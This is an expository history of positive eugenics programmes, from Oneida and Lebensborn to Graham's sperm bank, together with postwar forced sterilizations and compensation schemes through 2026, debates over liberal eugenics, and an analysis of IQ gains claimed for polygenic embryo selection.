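Positive eugenics tried to add supposedly superior people to the next generation, while sterilization and killing could only remove people from it. It was always the smaller part of the movement, but it is the closest historical precedent for copying chosen minds, because someone had to choose which people were worth having more of.

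### Planned matings at Oneida

In 1869, the year Galton published *Hereditary Genius*, the Oneida Community, a Christian commune in upstate New York, began planning which of its members would have children together. John Humphrey Noyes had founded it on the doctrine that believers could live without sin. The members shared their property, and every man counted as married to every woman. The men withheld ejaculation as birth control, so births stayed rare until Noyes wanted them. He believed that parents could pass on their spiritual progress, and at first he chose couples mainly for spiritual maturity.

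Thirty-eight men and fifty-three women pledged to take part. The women declared that they had "no rights or personal feelings in regard to childbearing" that should hinder Noyes's choices. The usual count is 58 live births by 1879, although some accounts give 45. Noyes fathered nine of the children, while the nine other men who had more than one averaged about two each. The community regarded him as its most spiritual member, so his own criterion favoured him. He was the only member exempt from the sessions in which the others criticized one another's character.

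In 1875 a committee under Noyes's son Theodore, a doctor and religious sceptic, took over for fifteen months and gave more weight to physical health. It refused only nine of 51 applications to have a child, but a refusal could be cruel. Mary Jones and Victor Hawley wanted a child together, but the community judged her too sickly and too likely to love her own child specially, which it considered selfish. She later had a stillborn baby by another man, and in 1877 she and Hawley left the community.

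The children were healthier than the American average. Theodore Noyes gave most of the credit to good sanitation and the rest to "a little common sense" about who mated with whom. They also grew up in a prosperous community, which had no comparison group of children born there without planning. The experiment ended after one generation, when the community gave up group marriage in August 1879. Two people born through the experiment reported on it to the eugenics congress of 1921, but the eugenicists took little notice, probably because they were promoting monogamy.

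### Medals and scholarships

American eugenicists preferred to reward married farmers. Mary Watts and Florence Sherbon had organized contests for healthy babies and thought the judges paid too little attention to heredity. With advice from Davenport, they held the first Fitter Families contest at the Kansas State Fair in 1920. According to the Eugenics Archive, the examination took three and a half hours. Families filled in a form about their relatives' traits, and specialists then tested their IQ, took blood and urine, looked for spinal defects, assessed temperament and asked about daily habits. Families that scored B+ or better received a medal inscribed "Yea, I have a goodly heritage", a line from the Psalms that the DNA Learning Center also used as a title.

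The grade mixed inherited traits with ones that a family could change in a few months. The examiners told some losers to drink more milk and encouraged them to come back the following year. In 1924 a third of the Kansas entrants had competed before. Nearly all the entrants were white, Protestant, native-born and educated, and they already thought well of themselves. No one appears to have checked whether the winners later had more children.

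The Pioneer Fund was founded in 1937 with money from the textile heir Wickliffe Draper. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Pioneer Fund* quotes its original mandate, which favoured people descended mainly from white settlers of the first thirteen states. The Fund's first project offered cash to officers of the US Army Air Corps. The American Philosophical Society's *Frederick Osborn* explains that the Fund chose them because the Corps was still all white and aviators seemed to embody eugenic fitness. Draper, a First World War veteran who called himself "colonel" for most of his life, also admired military officers.

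A survey of about 400 officers and their wives suggested that money worries kept their families small. The Fund therefore promised $4,000 towards the education of any child born in 1940 to an officer who already had at least three. *A Breed Apart* (Blackmon, 1999) reports that this was more than most officers earned in a year, but that only twelve children qualified. Blackmon traced eight, one of whom had died in infancy. The others were two air-conditioning repairmen, an electrician, a homebuilder, a factory supervisor, a nurse practitioner and a former teacher who inspected photographs on a production line. The repairmen were twin sons of one of the most famous test pilots of the 1940s. Two of their siblings, who received no money from the Fund, became doctors.

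Seven adults are too few to show whether the Fund had chosen parents with superior heredity. It is also unclear whether the money led to any additional births. According to the American Philosophical Society's account, the Fund later determined that the families had had more children than they otherwise might have. But Blackmon found that the Fund never contacted the families again after arranging the payments. The twins' mother already knew she was pregnant when she and her husband heard of the offer, so at least two of the twelve children would have been born anyway.

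### Lebensborn

Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, founded Lebensborn in 1935 as an association that ran maternity homes. The women who came to them were already pregnant, and many were unmarried and wanted to give birth in secret. Himmler hoped the homes would prevent abortions and so increase the number of births in Germany. Popular books and films have portrayed Lebensborn as a chain of Nazi stud farms where SS men mated with selected blonde women, but historians have found no evidence of organized matings.

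The SS admitted a woman to a Lebensborn home only if she and the child's father could show good health and "Aryan" ancestry. Some 7,000 to 8,000 children were born in the homes in Germany. Many of the mothers would have had their babies elsewhere, so nobody knows how many extra births the homes produced. Lebensborn also registered thousands of children of German soldiers and Norwegian women, and many of these children were tormented growing up because their fathers were German. The staff sent at least some disabled babies to the special wards where doctors killed disabled children.

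Lebensborn also took part in kidnapping children, a crime that the stud-farm story tends to hide. In Poland and other occupied countries, the SS took children whose hair, eyes and faces looked German to its racial examiners. Lebensborn gave some of them new names and false papers and placed them with German families. It seems to have handled several hundred of them. Estimates of the total kidnapped by all Nazi agencies run from about 20,000 to 200,000, and the highest figures are doubtful. In 1948 an American court at Nuremberg accepted that Lebensborn was a welfare organization and acquitted its leaders of the kidnapping charge. Historians have since shown that it was more deeply involved than the court believed.

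### Muller's list

Hermann Muller argued in 1932 that society must equalize conditions before selecting for better genes, and he thought socialism would make that possible. He was working in the Soviet Union when his book *Out of the Night* appeared in 1935. According to OUPblog, he proposed that women volunteer to be inseminated with the sperm of outstanding men, and he thought many would be proud to bear a child of Lenin or Darwin. He predicted that within a century or two most people could have the inborn quality of men like Lenin, Marx, Newton, Beethoven and Pushkin.

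Muller sent Stalin the book with a letter recommending the plan. Stalin disliked it, and Muller left the country in 1937. When he revived the idea in America after the war, he dropped Lenin and Marx from his examples and added Einstein and Lincoln. He dropped Lenin because he had changed his mind about communism, not because of anything to do with Lenin's genes. By then communism had destroyed Soviet genetics and killed some of his colleagues.

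He saw the danger of judging people by current opinion, so he wanted to freeze sperm and keep most of it until long after the donor had died, when people could judge the donor more calmly. The delay would have guarded against passing enthusiasms, but he still relied on reputation, as Galton had, and his scheme would have missed talented people who never became famous.

### The Repository for Germinal Choice

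Robert Graham, who had made a fortune from plastic eyeglass lenses, worked with Muller on the plan in the 1960s. The two fell out, partly because Muller wanted donors chosen for cooperativeness as well as intelligence. In 1980, thirteen years after Muller's death, Graham announced a bank in California that would offer the sperm of Nobel laureates. FOX 13 Seattle's *'Nobel Prize sperm bank' babies are all grown up* quotes him as wanting "a few more creative, intelligent people who otherwise might not be born".

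The journalist David Plotz investigated the bank for Slate in 2001 and found that most of what the public believed about it was false. Graham had approached more than two dozen laureates in California, and three had given sperm. Two of them cut their ties as soon as the press heard of it. The third, the physicist William Shockley, admitted donating but never did so again. No child is known to have come from a laureate's sperm.

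Graham's assistant, Paul Smith, then looked for young scientists who might win the prize later. He approached about a hundred men in four years, and perhaps six to ten became donors. At first he and Graham cared only about intelligence, but their clients also asked how tall, handsome and athletic a donor was. The two men began to advertise those qualities too. Graham later added athletes, artists and businessmen, but all the donors were white.

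Graham accepted almost any married woman who applied to the bank, although newspapers said the mothers had to belong to Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. In the first few years he turned away only two of several hundred applicants, one because she took lithium and one because she was obese and diabetic. Most of the women had infertile husbands and hoped to give their child a slight advantage. Many were doctors or nurses, who cared as much about the donors' medical histories as about their minds.

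The bank closed in 1999, two years after Graham died. The number of children born through it is usually given as about 215, though Slate first reported more than 240 and later 219. A few donors fathered many of them. *Donor White Meets His Daughter* (Plotz, 2002) describes one who had 19.

For his 2001 series, Plotz gathered details of 15 children from nine families, mostly through their parents. Parents said that about half a dozen had perfect school grades. Several were good musicians or athletes, and one had a developmental disability. Plotz called this "anecdote, not data", because proud parents are the most likely to answer a reporter. He later spoke to about 30 of the children and told The Harvard Crimson (*Shopping for Sperm*) that as a group they were certainly above average, but that he did not think the sperm had anything to do with it. He credited attentive mothers and prosperous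 homes, and said the cleverest teenager he met was the child of one of the less accomplished donors.

Plotz was right that the children's homes could explain the results, but he could not rule out an effect from the sperm. Differences in IQ are partly genetic, so a very able donor would probably have helped a little. The children's knowledge of their origins makes the results even harder to interpret. One sixteen-year-old, whose mother told him about the sperm bank because he wanted to attend wrestling school, said he now worked a bit harder because he thought he had potential.

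### Singapore's graduate mothers

In 1983 Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister, warned that graduate women were having about half as many children as women with no schooling. He told the country that ability was about 80 per cent nature and 20 per cent nurture. The next year his government gave graduate mothers with three or more children priority in choosing primary schools for them. It also offered S$10,000 to poor, less educated women under thirty who agreed to be sterilized after one or two children.

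A degree was a poor measure of inherited ability in Singapore, because many older women had grown up when families did not send their daughters to school. Prime Minister Lee and his wife, who had three children, did meet the criterion, as both had first-class law degrees from Cambridge.

The scheme angered graduates as well as the mothers it slighted, and female students protested against it. The ruling party's share of the vote fell by about thirteen percentage points in the December 1984 election, although voters had other complaints too. The government withdrew the school priority in 1985 but kept tax relief for educated mothers, a matchmaking agency for graduates and the sterilization grant. The priority cannot have produced many births, because children start primary school at six or seven, and those who benefited before it ended had been born years before Lee's speech.

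### How much a defender can claim

The people who ran these programmes usually admired people like themselves. This need not have been cynical, since people know most about the talents they have worked at and easily mistake them for talent in general. Graham fits the pattern less well, because Mother Jones' *Genius Envy* (2005) suggests that he coveted brilliance partly because he knew he lacked it. But he believed that intelligent people had a duty to multiply, and he had eight children.

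*Defending eugenics*, a present-day paper that draws on Galton and Muller, argues that new norms about reproduction could greatly improve the human population, as breeding has improved animals. The ordinary careers of a few pilots' children do not refute this. Suppose a Repository donor had an IQ of 145 and the mother and her husband both scored 100. With a heritability of 0.5, the breeders' formula predicts that the donor's child would score about 111 on average, against 100 for the husband's. This estimate is generous, because Graham chose donors by their careers rather than by tests, but the difference would be a real gain for one family.

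More than 75 million Americans were born while the bank was open, so 215 such children would have raised their average by only about 0.00003 points. Selinger, in *What ever happened to the children*, quotes a donor who said that giving sperm felt like "pissing in the ocean".

Graham had once described the bank as an experiment to prove that genes control intelligence, but he never set up a comparison to test whether the gain was real. He could have compared about thirty children from the bank with thirty conceived with ordinary donors' sperm, by mothers with similar education and income. That would usually have been enough to detect a difference of eleven points. When the bank closed, its staff destroyed the remaining sperm, and nobody would tell Plotz what had happened to the records.

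Graham's sperm bank is easier to defend for how it treated families. He charged nothing for the sperm, screened his donors for disease and helped couples have children they badly wanted. He forced nobody to take part and prevented nobody from having children. That is not true of Lebensborn, and it is hard to claim of Oneida. The children had not agreed to the expectations placed on them. Doron Blake, the best known of them, resented his, but most of those Plotz heard about did not seem to mind.

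Graham also changed the fertility business in a way he had not planned. According to a passage from Plotz's book quoted by Econlib (2010), many mothers said they had picked the Repository because nowhere else let them choose. Other sperm banks noticed and expanded their donor descriptions from a few lines to dozens of pages.

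## Continuation, repeal, apology and compensation, 1945–2026

Eugenic sterilization went on for decades after the defeat of Nazi Germany. North Carolina carried out most of its roughly 7,600 sterilizations after 1945, Sweden did not repeal its law until 1975, and Japan passed a new sterilization law in 1948.

### From heredity to public spending

North Carolina set up a Eugenics Board of five state officials in 1933. Unlike most states, it let social workers petition to sterilize people living at home. As more Black families gained access to welfare in the 1950s and 1960s, the board increasingly focused on Black women, who made up a majority of its cases by the late 1960s.

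Elaine Riddick was fourteen when she gave birth in 1968 after a rape. The board had approved her sterilization on the grounds that she was feebleminded and promiscuous, and her grandmother, who could not read, had signed the form with an X. Doctors sterilized her straight after the birth. Riddick found out years later, when she was married and could not conceive.

Some officials thought they were helping people. Wallace Kuralt, who ran the welfare department in Charlotte, promoted sterilization and birth control as ways out of poverty. The historian Johanna Schoen found that some women used the state eugenics board to get sterilizations that doctors would otherwise have refused them.

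Officials had been counting the cost of "defective" families since Dugdale's estimate for the Jukes, but by the 1960s they could argue from cost alone. A child on welfare cost the county the same whether or not the mother's low test score was hereditary, so officials no longer needed a family pedigree as evidence.

Sweden had extended its law in 1941 to people whose "asocial" way of life supposedly made them unfit to raise children. Doctors sometimes required a woman to accept sterilization before allowing an abortion, and institutions required it before discharging a patient. Many Swedish consent forms are therefore poor evidence that the patient freely agreed, as is Priddy's claim that Willie Mallory had asked for her operation.

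Japan's Eugenic Protection Law was in force from 1948 to 1996. Its stated aims were to prevent the birth of "inferior descendants" and to protect mothers' health, and parliament passed it unanimously amid worry about overpopulation and illegal abortion. The health ministry's *旧優生保護法に係るこれまでの経緯* lists 14,566 sterilizations that local boards approved for conditions the law treated as hereditary, and 1,909 for mental illness or intellectual disability that it did not treat as hereditary. Neither kind required the patient's consent. Another 8,518 people formally consented, 1,551 of them because of leprosy, which is an infection. So about one in seven of the 24,993 operations had no hereditary ground even on the law's own terms. In a leaflet, the government now admits that doctors and officials often deceived people or told them nothing.

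In the United States, the federal agency that runs hospitals for Native Americans sterilized thousands of women in the 1970s without any eugenics law. The Independent's *New Mexico launches investigation of forced sterilization of Native American women* describes how Jean Whitehorse, a 22-year-old Navajo mother, went into a New Mexico hospital in 1972 with a ruptured appendix. While she was in extreme pain, staff gave her many forms, and a nurse held the pen in Whitehorse's hand. When she later had trouble conceiving, she learned that surgeons had tied her tubes.

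In 1974 the physician Connie Redbird Uri alleged that the Indian Health Service had sterilized as many as a quarter of its female patients of childbearing age. Federal auditors then counted 3,406 sterilizations of women between 1973 and 1976 in four of the agency's twelve service areas. This figure includes women who wanted the operation, though it is often misread as the number sterilized by force. It leaves out eight service areas and all other years. The auditors found that most patients had signed forms that did not meet federal rules on informed consent. They interviewed none of the women, saying that interviews "would not be productive", and cited a study in which heart patients in New York had trouble remembering what their doctors had told them.

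The Danish state wanted fewer births in Greenland. El Periódico's *Dinamarca indemnizará a miles de mujeres nativas groenlandesas por imponerles anticonceptivos* (2026) reports that doctors fitted at least 4,500 women and girls, some only twelve, with intrauterine devices from the 1960s until 1991, in a number of cases without their consent. El Español's *Dinamarca indemnizará a miles de mujeres de Groenlandia por implantarles anticonceptivos* (2026) reports that half of Greenland's fertile women had one by 1970. Defenders of the campaign say that the island had one of the world's highest birth rates, that the devices were meant to reduce abortions among young women, and that Greenland's own authorities did not object. None of these reasons justifies fitting a device without consent. The campaign was not eugenics in Galton's sense, since it did not try to pick out parents it considered inferior,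 but the women who were not asked had no more choice than they would have had before a eugenics board.

### What repudiation consisted of

The Nuremberg courts dealt with only a small part of German sterilization. At the doctors' trial of 1946–47, prosecutors charged defendants over experiments in which camp doctors used X-rays, drugs and surgery to look for a cheap way to sterilize whole populations. They brought no charges over the hundreds of thousands of operations under the 1933 law. Those were mostly acts of a government against its own citizens, many of them in peacetime, and much of the United States had similar laws. In a later trial, lawyers defending the SS officer Otto Hofmann cited Holmes's opinion in Buck v. Bell.

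UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, issued statements on race in 1950 and 1951. The first said there was no proof that human groups differ in their inborn mental characteristics. Some geneticists and anthropologists thought this went too far and drafted the more cautious second statement, to which Ronald Fisher still objected. Both statements undercut the racial claims behind the immigration quotas, but neither ruled out sterilizing disabled people. UNESCO's first director, Julian Huxley, was a eugenicist who had written in 1946 that the agency should study eugenics "so that much that now is unthinkable may at least become thinkable".

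The eugenics societies changed their names slowly, and partly for tactical reasons. The American Eugenics Society renamed its journal *Social Biology* in 1969 and itself a few years later. Its long-time leader Frederick Osborn had written in 1968 that eugenic goals were most likely to be attained under another name. The British society became the Galton Institute in 1989 and the Adelphi Genetics Forum in 2021. Some members had also changed their views, but the new names are poor evidence of that.

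Repeal did more to protect people. Alberta repealed its law in 1972, Virginia in 1974 and California in 1979, and North Carolina abolished its board in 1977. But repeal did not stop every abuse. California's state auditor found that 144 women had their tubes tied while in state prison between 2005 and 2013, at least 39 of them without proper consent.

The Supreme Court has never expressly overruled its 1927 decision in Buck v. Bell, though few lawyers expect that it would approve Virginia's Act today. When former patients sued Virginia in 1980, a federal judge rejected their claim that the sterilizations had been unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court had upheld the law. He let them pursue a complaint that the state had never told them that it had sterilized them. In the settlement of 1985, Virginia agreed to help people find out whether they had been sterilized and to offer counselling,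 but it paid them nothing. Carrie Buck's half-sister Doris was among those who had not known. She had spent decades trying to have children, and believed that her operation had been to remove her appendix.

### Who got paid

Alberta made the first large payments because Leilani Muir sued. The province had sterilized her in 1959, when she was fourteen, after telling her she was having her appendix out. She had scored 64 on an IQ test at the institution where she lived, but scored 89 as an adult. In 1996 a judge awarded her about C$740,000, and hundreds of others sued. In 1998 the provincial government introduced a bill to cap their compensation by overriding their constitutional rights. It withdrew the bill almost immediately, after a public outcry, and then settled the lawsuits.

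| Place | Years from repeal to first general payment | Sum per person | Who qualified | Number paid, and approximate number sterilized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta | 26 (1972–1998) | Up to C$100,000 in the 1998 settlement; about C$330,000 on average in that of 1999 | People sterilized under the Act who brought claims | More than 700 of 2,800 |
| Sweden | 24 (1975–1999) | 175,000 kronor | Living people who had not freely consented | About 1,600 of 63,000 |
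| North Carolina | 37 (1977–2014) | About $45,000 | People sterilized through the Eugenics Board and alive in June 2013 | 220 of 7,600 |
| Virginia | About 41 (1974–2015) | $25,000 | People sterilized under the Act and alive in February 2015 | First budget covered 16, of about 8,000 |
| California | 43 (1979–2022) | $35,000 | Living people sterilized in state institutions under the eugenics laws, or later in state prisons | About 120 of 20,000, plus the prison cases |
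| Japan, 2019 law | 23 (1996–2019) | 3.2 million yen | Living people | 1,198 of 25,000 |
| Japan, 2025 law | 29 (1996–2025) | 15 million yen; 5 million for a spouse | People sterilized and their spouses, or surviving relatives | 933 of 25,000, plus spouses and relatives |

Most of these schemes came too late for many victims. A legislature that pays only survivors saves money by delaying, because fewer are alive each year. The table measures the wait from repeal, so it understates how long people waited. Someone sterilized by North Carolina in 1933 would have waited 81 years. Alberta paid about a quarter of the people it had sterilized, a far higher share than anywhere else. More of them were still alive because Alberta paid relatively early and had sterilized many as children or teenagers.

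Eligibility rules excluded many survivors. North Carolina received nearly 800 claims and approved 220. The law covered only the Eugenics Board's cases, so the state refused some people because county welfare officials or local doctors had sterilized them without consulting the board, and so without even the weak safeguard of a hearing.

Japan handled this problem better. Akinai (2026) reports in *旧優生保護法の補償審査、第20回部会で49件中23件を認定* that the compensation law also covers people sterilized outside the formal procedures. Few records survive, as TRT World noted when the 2019 law passed, so a review panel approves a claim if the claimant's own account is plausible on its face and not clearly unreasonable. At its October 2026 meeting, the panel approved 23 of 49 claims, rejected 18 and deferred the rest.

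Few people have applied to the 2025 scheme, even though its rules are generous. By the end of September 2026 it had received 2,847 claims, including those from spouses, relatives and women who had undergone eugenic abortions. It had approved 2,061, but only 933 of these were for the larger payment to living people who had been sterilized. New claims fell from 490 in February 2025 to 42 in September 2026, and the deadline is January 2030. In Jiji Press's *Takaichi Meets with Forced Sterilization Victims* (2026), the victims' lawyer Koji Niisato says that some people may not have heard of the law and others may still feel unable to speak.

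Writing to people directly seems to help them get compensation. Yamagata prefecture's *旧優生保護法補償金等支給の認定及び相談・請求件数について* (2025) lists 71 cases for individual notification. By December 2025, the prefecture had notified 21 and approved 11. Some of the other 50 people may have died or moved away. But privacy is a reason for caution, since a letter could reveal a sterilization to a family that doesn't know about it.

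### What made correction possible

A victim's testimony often started the process but rarely succeeded without documents. Schoen obtained North Carolina's sealed board records and shared them with the Winston-Salem Journal, which published a series on the programme in 2002. The governor apologized within days. Virginia's governor had apologized that May, on the seventy-fifth anniversary of Buck v. Bell, and California's followed in 2003. These apologies cost the states little, and none of the three paid anyone for at least another twelve years.

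Victims also needed courts that would hear them. In Japan a woman sued in January 2018, and others followed. The government argued that a twenty-year limit on claims had run out. Under that argument, someone sterilized in 1960 lost the right to sue in 1980, when the law that authorized the operation was still in force. On 3 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the sterilization provisions had been unconstitutional from the start, and that the state would be abusing its rights if it relied on the time limit. Parliament passed the larger compensation scheme three months later. The 2019 law had offered about a fifth as much, so access to the courts plainly increased the compensation available to victims.

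German victims had much less success while they were alive. West Germany's main compensation law generally excluded people sterilized under the 1933 law, because officials did not count them as victims of racial, political or religious persecution. From 1980 they could apply for a single payment of 5,000 marks. The Bundestag motion *Opfer von NS-„Euthanasie” und Zwangssterilisation* (2024) declares that people sterilized or killed under the Nazi programmes must be recognized as persecuted by the regime. Parliament adopted it unanimously at the end of January, according to one of its initiators in *Den Opfern ihre Geschichte zurückgeben* (Politik & Kultur), and a notice from CBP, a Catholic association of disability services, gives the year as 2025. The motion calls for a nationwide effort to find and preserve patient files but provides no new compensation. By then, more than ninety years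 after the 1933 law took effect, very few of the people it harmed can have been alive.

Denmark acted sooner for the women of Greenland. On 27 August 2026 its parliament voted by 100 to 10 to pay 300,000 kroner, about $47,000, to each woman given an IUD without consent or, as B.T.'s *Folketinget vedtager godtgørelse til grønlandske kvinder som fik opsat spiral* (2026) puts it, without sufficient consent. A group of 143 women had already sued for 43 million kroner, also about 300,000 each, and El Español expects the case to reach court in 2027. The lawsuit probably helped set the amount, but Denmark had another reason to pay. GZERO Media's *Denmark pays for its past* notes that it was trying to strengthen relations with Greenland after Donald Trump's threats to annex the island.

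Canada has concentrated on preventing new cases. Bill S-228 became law on 15 June 2026. It explicitly makes sterilization without informed consent aggravated assault, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, according to Survivors Circle for Reproductive Justice (2026), an Indigenous organization that keeps a register of forced sterilizations. Some doctors' groups objected because they feared the bill would make doctors hesitate in emergencies, according to Global News' *Long-awaited bill criminalizing forced sterilization set to become law*.

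Nobody knows how many people a Canadian compensation scheme would have to cover. Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation (2026) gives the Survivors Circle's estimate as 12,000 to 15,000 living survivors. Global News reports it as up to 15,000 Indigenous people sterilized since the 1890s, most of whom would be dead if the operations were spread evenly over that time. Both say the most recent sterilization was in 2025.

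New Mexico's legislature voted in early 2026 to investigate the sterilization of Native American women and other women of colour, with findings due by the end of 2027. The inquiry could interview the women, which the federal auditors refused to do. Whitehorse, who told nobody about her sterilization for nearly forty years, is now in her mid-seventies. The federal government holds many of the records, and the law professor Sarah Deer warns that the state's findings will be limited without its cooperation.

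## Parents and markets in place of the state, 1990s–2026

Governments and their doctors did most of the harm in these programmes, and some philosophers concluded that genetic selection would be acceptable if the state gave up control of it. Their position, liberal eugenics, leaves the choice to parents and markets, while the state stays neutral about which traits are best. Its defenders developed it long before anyone could buy a prediction of an embryo's IQ.

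### The genetic supermarket

The American philosopher Robert Nozick sketched a "genetic supermarket" in a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It would fill parents' individual orders, within certain moral limits. He complained that biologists had overlooked this option and kept asking which types of person were best and who should control their production. He thought the supermarket's great virtue was that nobody would make a central decision about the future human type. He also wondered whether parents' choices would converge on a few types anyway, and he allowed that a government might step in to protect a ratio such as that of boys to girls.

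Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, popularized the term "liberal eugenics" in a 1998 article and defended the idea in a 2004 book of that name. He wrote that the old eugenicists had wanted citizens from a single mould, while state neutrality distinguished the liberal kind. He argued mainly from upbringing: parents may send a child to a better school to make her cleverer, so he saw no reason in principle to forbid them from making her cleverer through her genes. The comparison also limits genetic choices, because parents shouldn't raise a child to be fit for only one kind of life.

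In 2001, the Australian philosopher Julian Savulescu argued that parents have a moral reason, and not merely a right, to select among possible children. His principle of "procreative beneficence" holds that they should pick the child whose life is likely to go best, or at least as well as any other's. He imagined a couple with two embryos, identical except that one is predisposed to asthma. Hardly anyone would choose between them at random. He thought the same reasoning applied to intelligence, which helps with almost any plan of life. In his view, doctors could try to persuade parents but not force them, and he would allow selection even if it increased inequality. Cohn, Barlevy and Lázaro-Muñoz (2026), in *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, found the principle cited often in support of embryo screening.

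In *Can 'eugenics' be defended?* (2021), Walter Veit, Jonathan Anomaly, Agar, Peter Singer and two colleagues complained that people were arguing about whether to call new techniques eugenics instead of whether the techniques were right. They have a point, since a bad name does not make a practice wrong. But the name also refers to a century of people choosing who should be born, and that history is some evidence of how such choices go wrong.

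### Objections that don't depend on force

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) that someone whose genes another person had chosen for a purpose might not be able to see herself as the sole author of her life. A teenager can argue with her parents about piano lessons and quit, but she can't undo their choice of her genes. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, since one can assume the child would have agreed.

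Defenders reply that nobody chooses their own genes, and that a mother tongue is almost as hard to undo as a genetic choice. Habermas's argument is also weaker against selection than against editing, because selection does not alter the embryo, and without it the parents would probably have had a different child. These replies do not answer his concern about parental expectations, which at least one child conceived through the Repository for Germinal Choice resented.

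Michael Sandel, an American philosopher, was more concerned about the parents. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007) he argued that parents who try to control which traits their children are born with lose a valuable habit of accepting children as they come. They also become responsible for what used to be luck, so other people may blame a mother for having a disabled child. Frances Kamm answered that parents can choose a good trait out of concern for the child, without craving control. Her answer doesn't address the blame. Fechtel's *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (2026) describes how the embryo-testing company Nucleus Genomics ran ads across New York's subway with slogans such as "Have a smarter baby", and suggests that future parents will now worry about whether they are doing everything they should.

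Truthout's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics*, an opinion piece by a geneticist, reports disability advocates' warning that screening devalues disabled people by setting a biological standard for a good life, one that only the wealthy will be able to afford. Defenders of screening usually reply that a woman who takes folic acid to prevent spina bifida doesn't insult people who have it. But folic acid protects the child she is going to have, while selection replaces one possible child with another because of a single trait.

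Free choice can also change who is born faster than compulsory sterilization did. Denmark offered prenatal screening to every pregnant woman from 2004, and births of children with Down syndrome fell from around 60 a year to about 30. By comparison, Fisher's disputed figure for sterilization was a fall of 17 per cent in a generation.

In *Backdoor to Eugenics* (1990), the sociologist Troy Duster argued that eugenics would return through medical screening and treatment rather than through an openly eugenic programme. One of his examples was sickle cell screening in the 1970s, when several American states made testing compulsory for Black residents and some institutions turned away healthy carriers. Laws can prevent some of this discrimination. Since 2008, federal law has barred American employers and health insurers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information, although life insurers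 still can.

Robert Sparrow, another Australian philosopher, used Savulescu's principle to challenge the idea that free choice protects diversity. He argued in 2011 that if all parents should choose the child expected to have the best life, parents in the same society should look for much the same traits. Where prejudice makes life worse for girls or people with dark skin, the principle seems to imply that parents should avoid having them. Defenders answer that people flourish in different ways, and that the remedy for prejudice is to change society. They are probably right that people with different temperaments can flourish, but most parents share preferences about health and test scores.

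The sex ratio that Nozick mentioned is a real example of parents' choices converging. In South Korea, where parents used ultrasound to identify and abort girls, about 116 boys were born for every 100 girls in 1990, compared with a natural figure of about 105. The state was already trying to prevent this by forbidding doctors from telling parents the sex of a fetus. The ratio returned to normal by about 2007, largely because parents no longer valued sons so much more than daughters.

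### Choosing among ten embryos

Around 1990, doctors began using genetic tests to select embryos, to avoid serious diseases caused by a single gene. During in vitro fertilization (IVF), a clinic fertilizes several eggs in a laboratory. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* explains that staff remove a few cells from each embryo five to seven days later and test them. A company can use the DNA to calculate polygenic scores, and the parents decide which embryo to transfer to the womb, but no one edits the embryos' genes.

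The benefit of selecting embryos by polygenic score depends on how many embryos there are, how much they vary, and how well the score predicts differences between siblings. Accuracy among unrelated people is a poor guide, because children with high scores often also grow up in homes that help them do well, whereas embryos from one couple would share a home. These embryos also vary less than unrelated people do, because only half of the genetic variation in a population lies within families, as The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains.

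For IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15, the expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo over a random one is

E(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts after removing the effects of different homes. Dividing it by two leaves the part found within families. E(n) is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies, on average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

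Suppose a couple whose children would average an IQ of 100 have ten embryos, and the score used to rank them has an R² of 19 per cent. The embryos' predicted IQs would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. On average, the highest prediction would be about 107, the next 105, and the lowest 93. Choosing the top embryo would gain about seven points over choosing at random. Doubling that gain would take around a thousand embryos.

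| Share of variation predicted (R²) | Best of five, against average | Best of ten, against average | Best of ten, against worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 per cent, the older score used by The Infinitesimal | 2.7 points | 3.6 points | 7.2 points |
| 14 per cent, its estimate of the ceiling | 4.6 points | 6.1 points | 12.2 points |
| 19 per cent, claimed by Nucleus in 2026 | 5.4 points | 7.1 points | 14.2 points |

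### Three points, nine or fourteen

The published estimates differ less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) cites a 2019 study in *Cell* that put the average gain at about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten. This is the gain over an embryo chosen without the score, which is what a couple would be paying for.

Fechtel reports that a scientist at Herasight, a rival of Nucleus, claimed a boost of up to 9 points, and Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gives a range of 6 to 9. These also seem to be average gains, but for different numbers of embryos. Herasight says its score correlates at about 0.45 with general intelligence within families. By the formula, that gives between 5 and 6 points with five embryos, more than 7 with ten and about 9 with twenty. An older analysis, *Embryo Selection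 For Intelligence*, gives 9 points as the maximum gain from ten embryos with a perfect score based on common genetic variants.

On 18 September 2026 Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced that its new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker, the company's technical paper gives 14.3 points as the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) also says that the figure is not a gain for the child. Nucleus's paper puts the benefit of choosing the top embryo over an average one at half the gap, about seven points. Parents could gain fourteen only if they would otherwise have picked the lowest-scoring embryo, which they could not have identified without the test.

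The real disagreement is therefore between about three points and seven. Some of the difference comes from better genetic scores, and some from a correction for an unreliable test. Nucleus checked its predictions against a short verbal and numerical test that British volunteers took for the UK Biobank, a research database. Results on such a test vary from day to day, and genes cannot predict that variation, so the company adjusted its result upwards. The correction is reasonable, but it assumes that whatever the test measures consistently is general intelligence. If the test's reliability is about 0.6, as one study found, the uncorrected gain from ten embryos would be about five and a half points. The correction also explains how Nucleus can claim 19 per cent when The Infinitesimal, which did not make the same adjustment, put the ceiling at 14.

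An average gain is a poor guide to how one child will turn out. If the IQs of siblings correlate at about 0.5, the top-scoring of ten embryos would be the most intelligent only about one time in four, and would be less intelligent than a randomly chosen one of the other nine about three times in ten. The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, had good reason to recommend in September 2026 that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately tell which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal.

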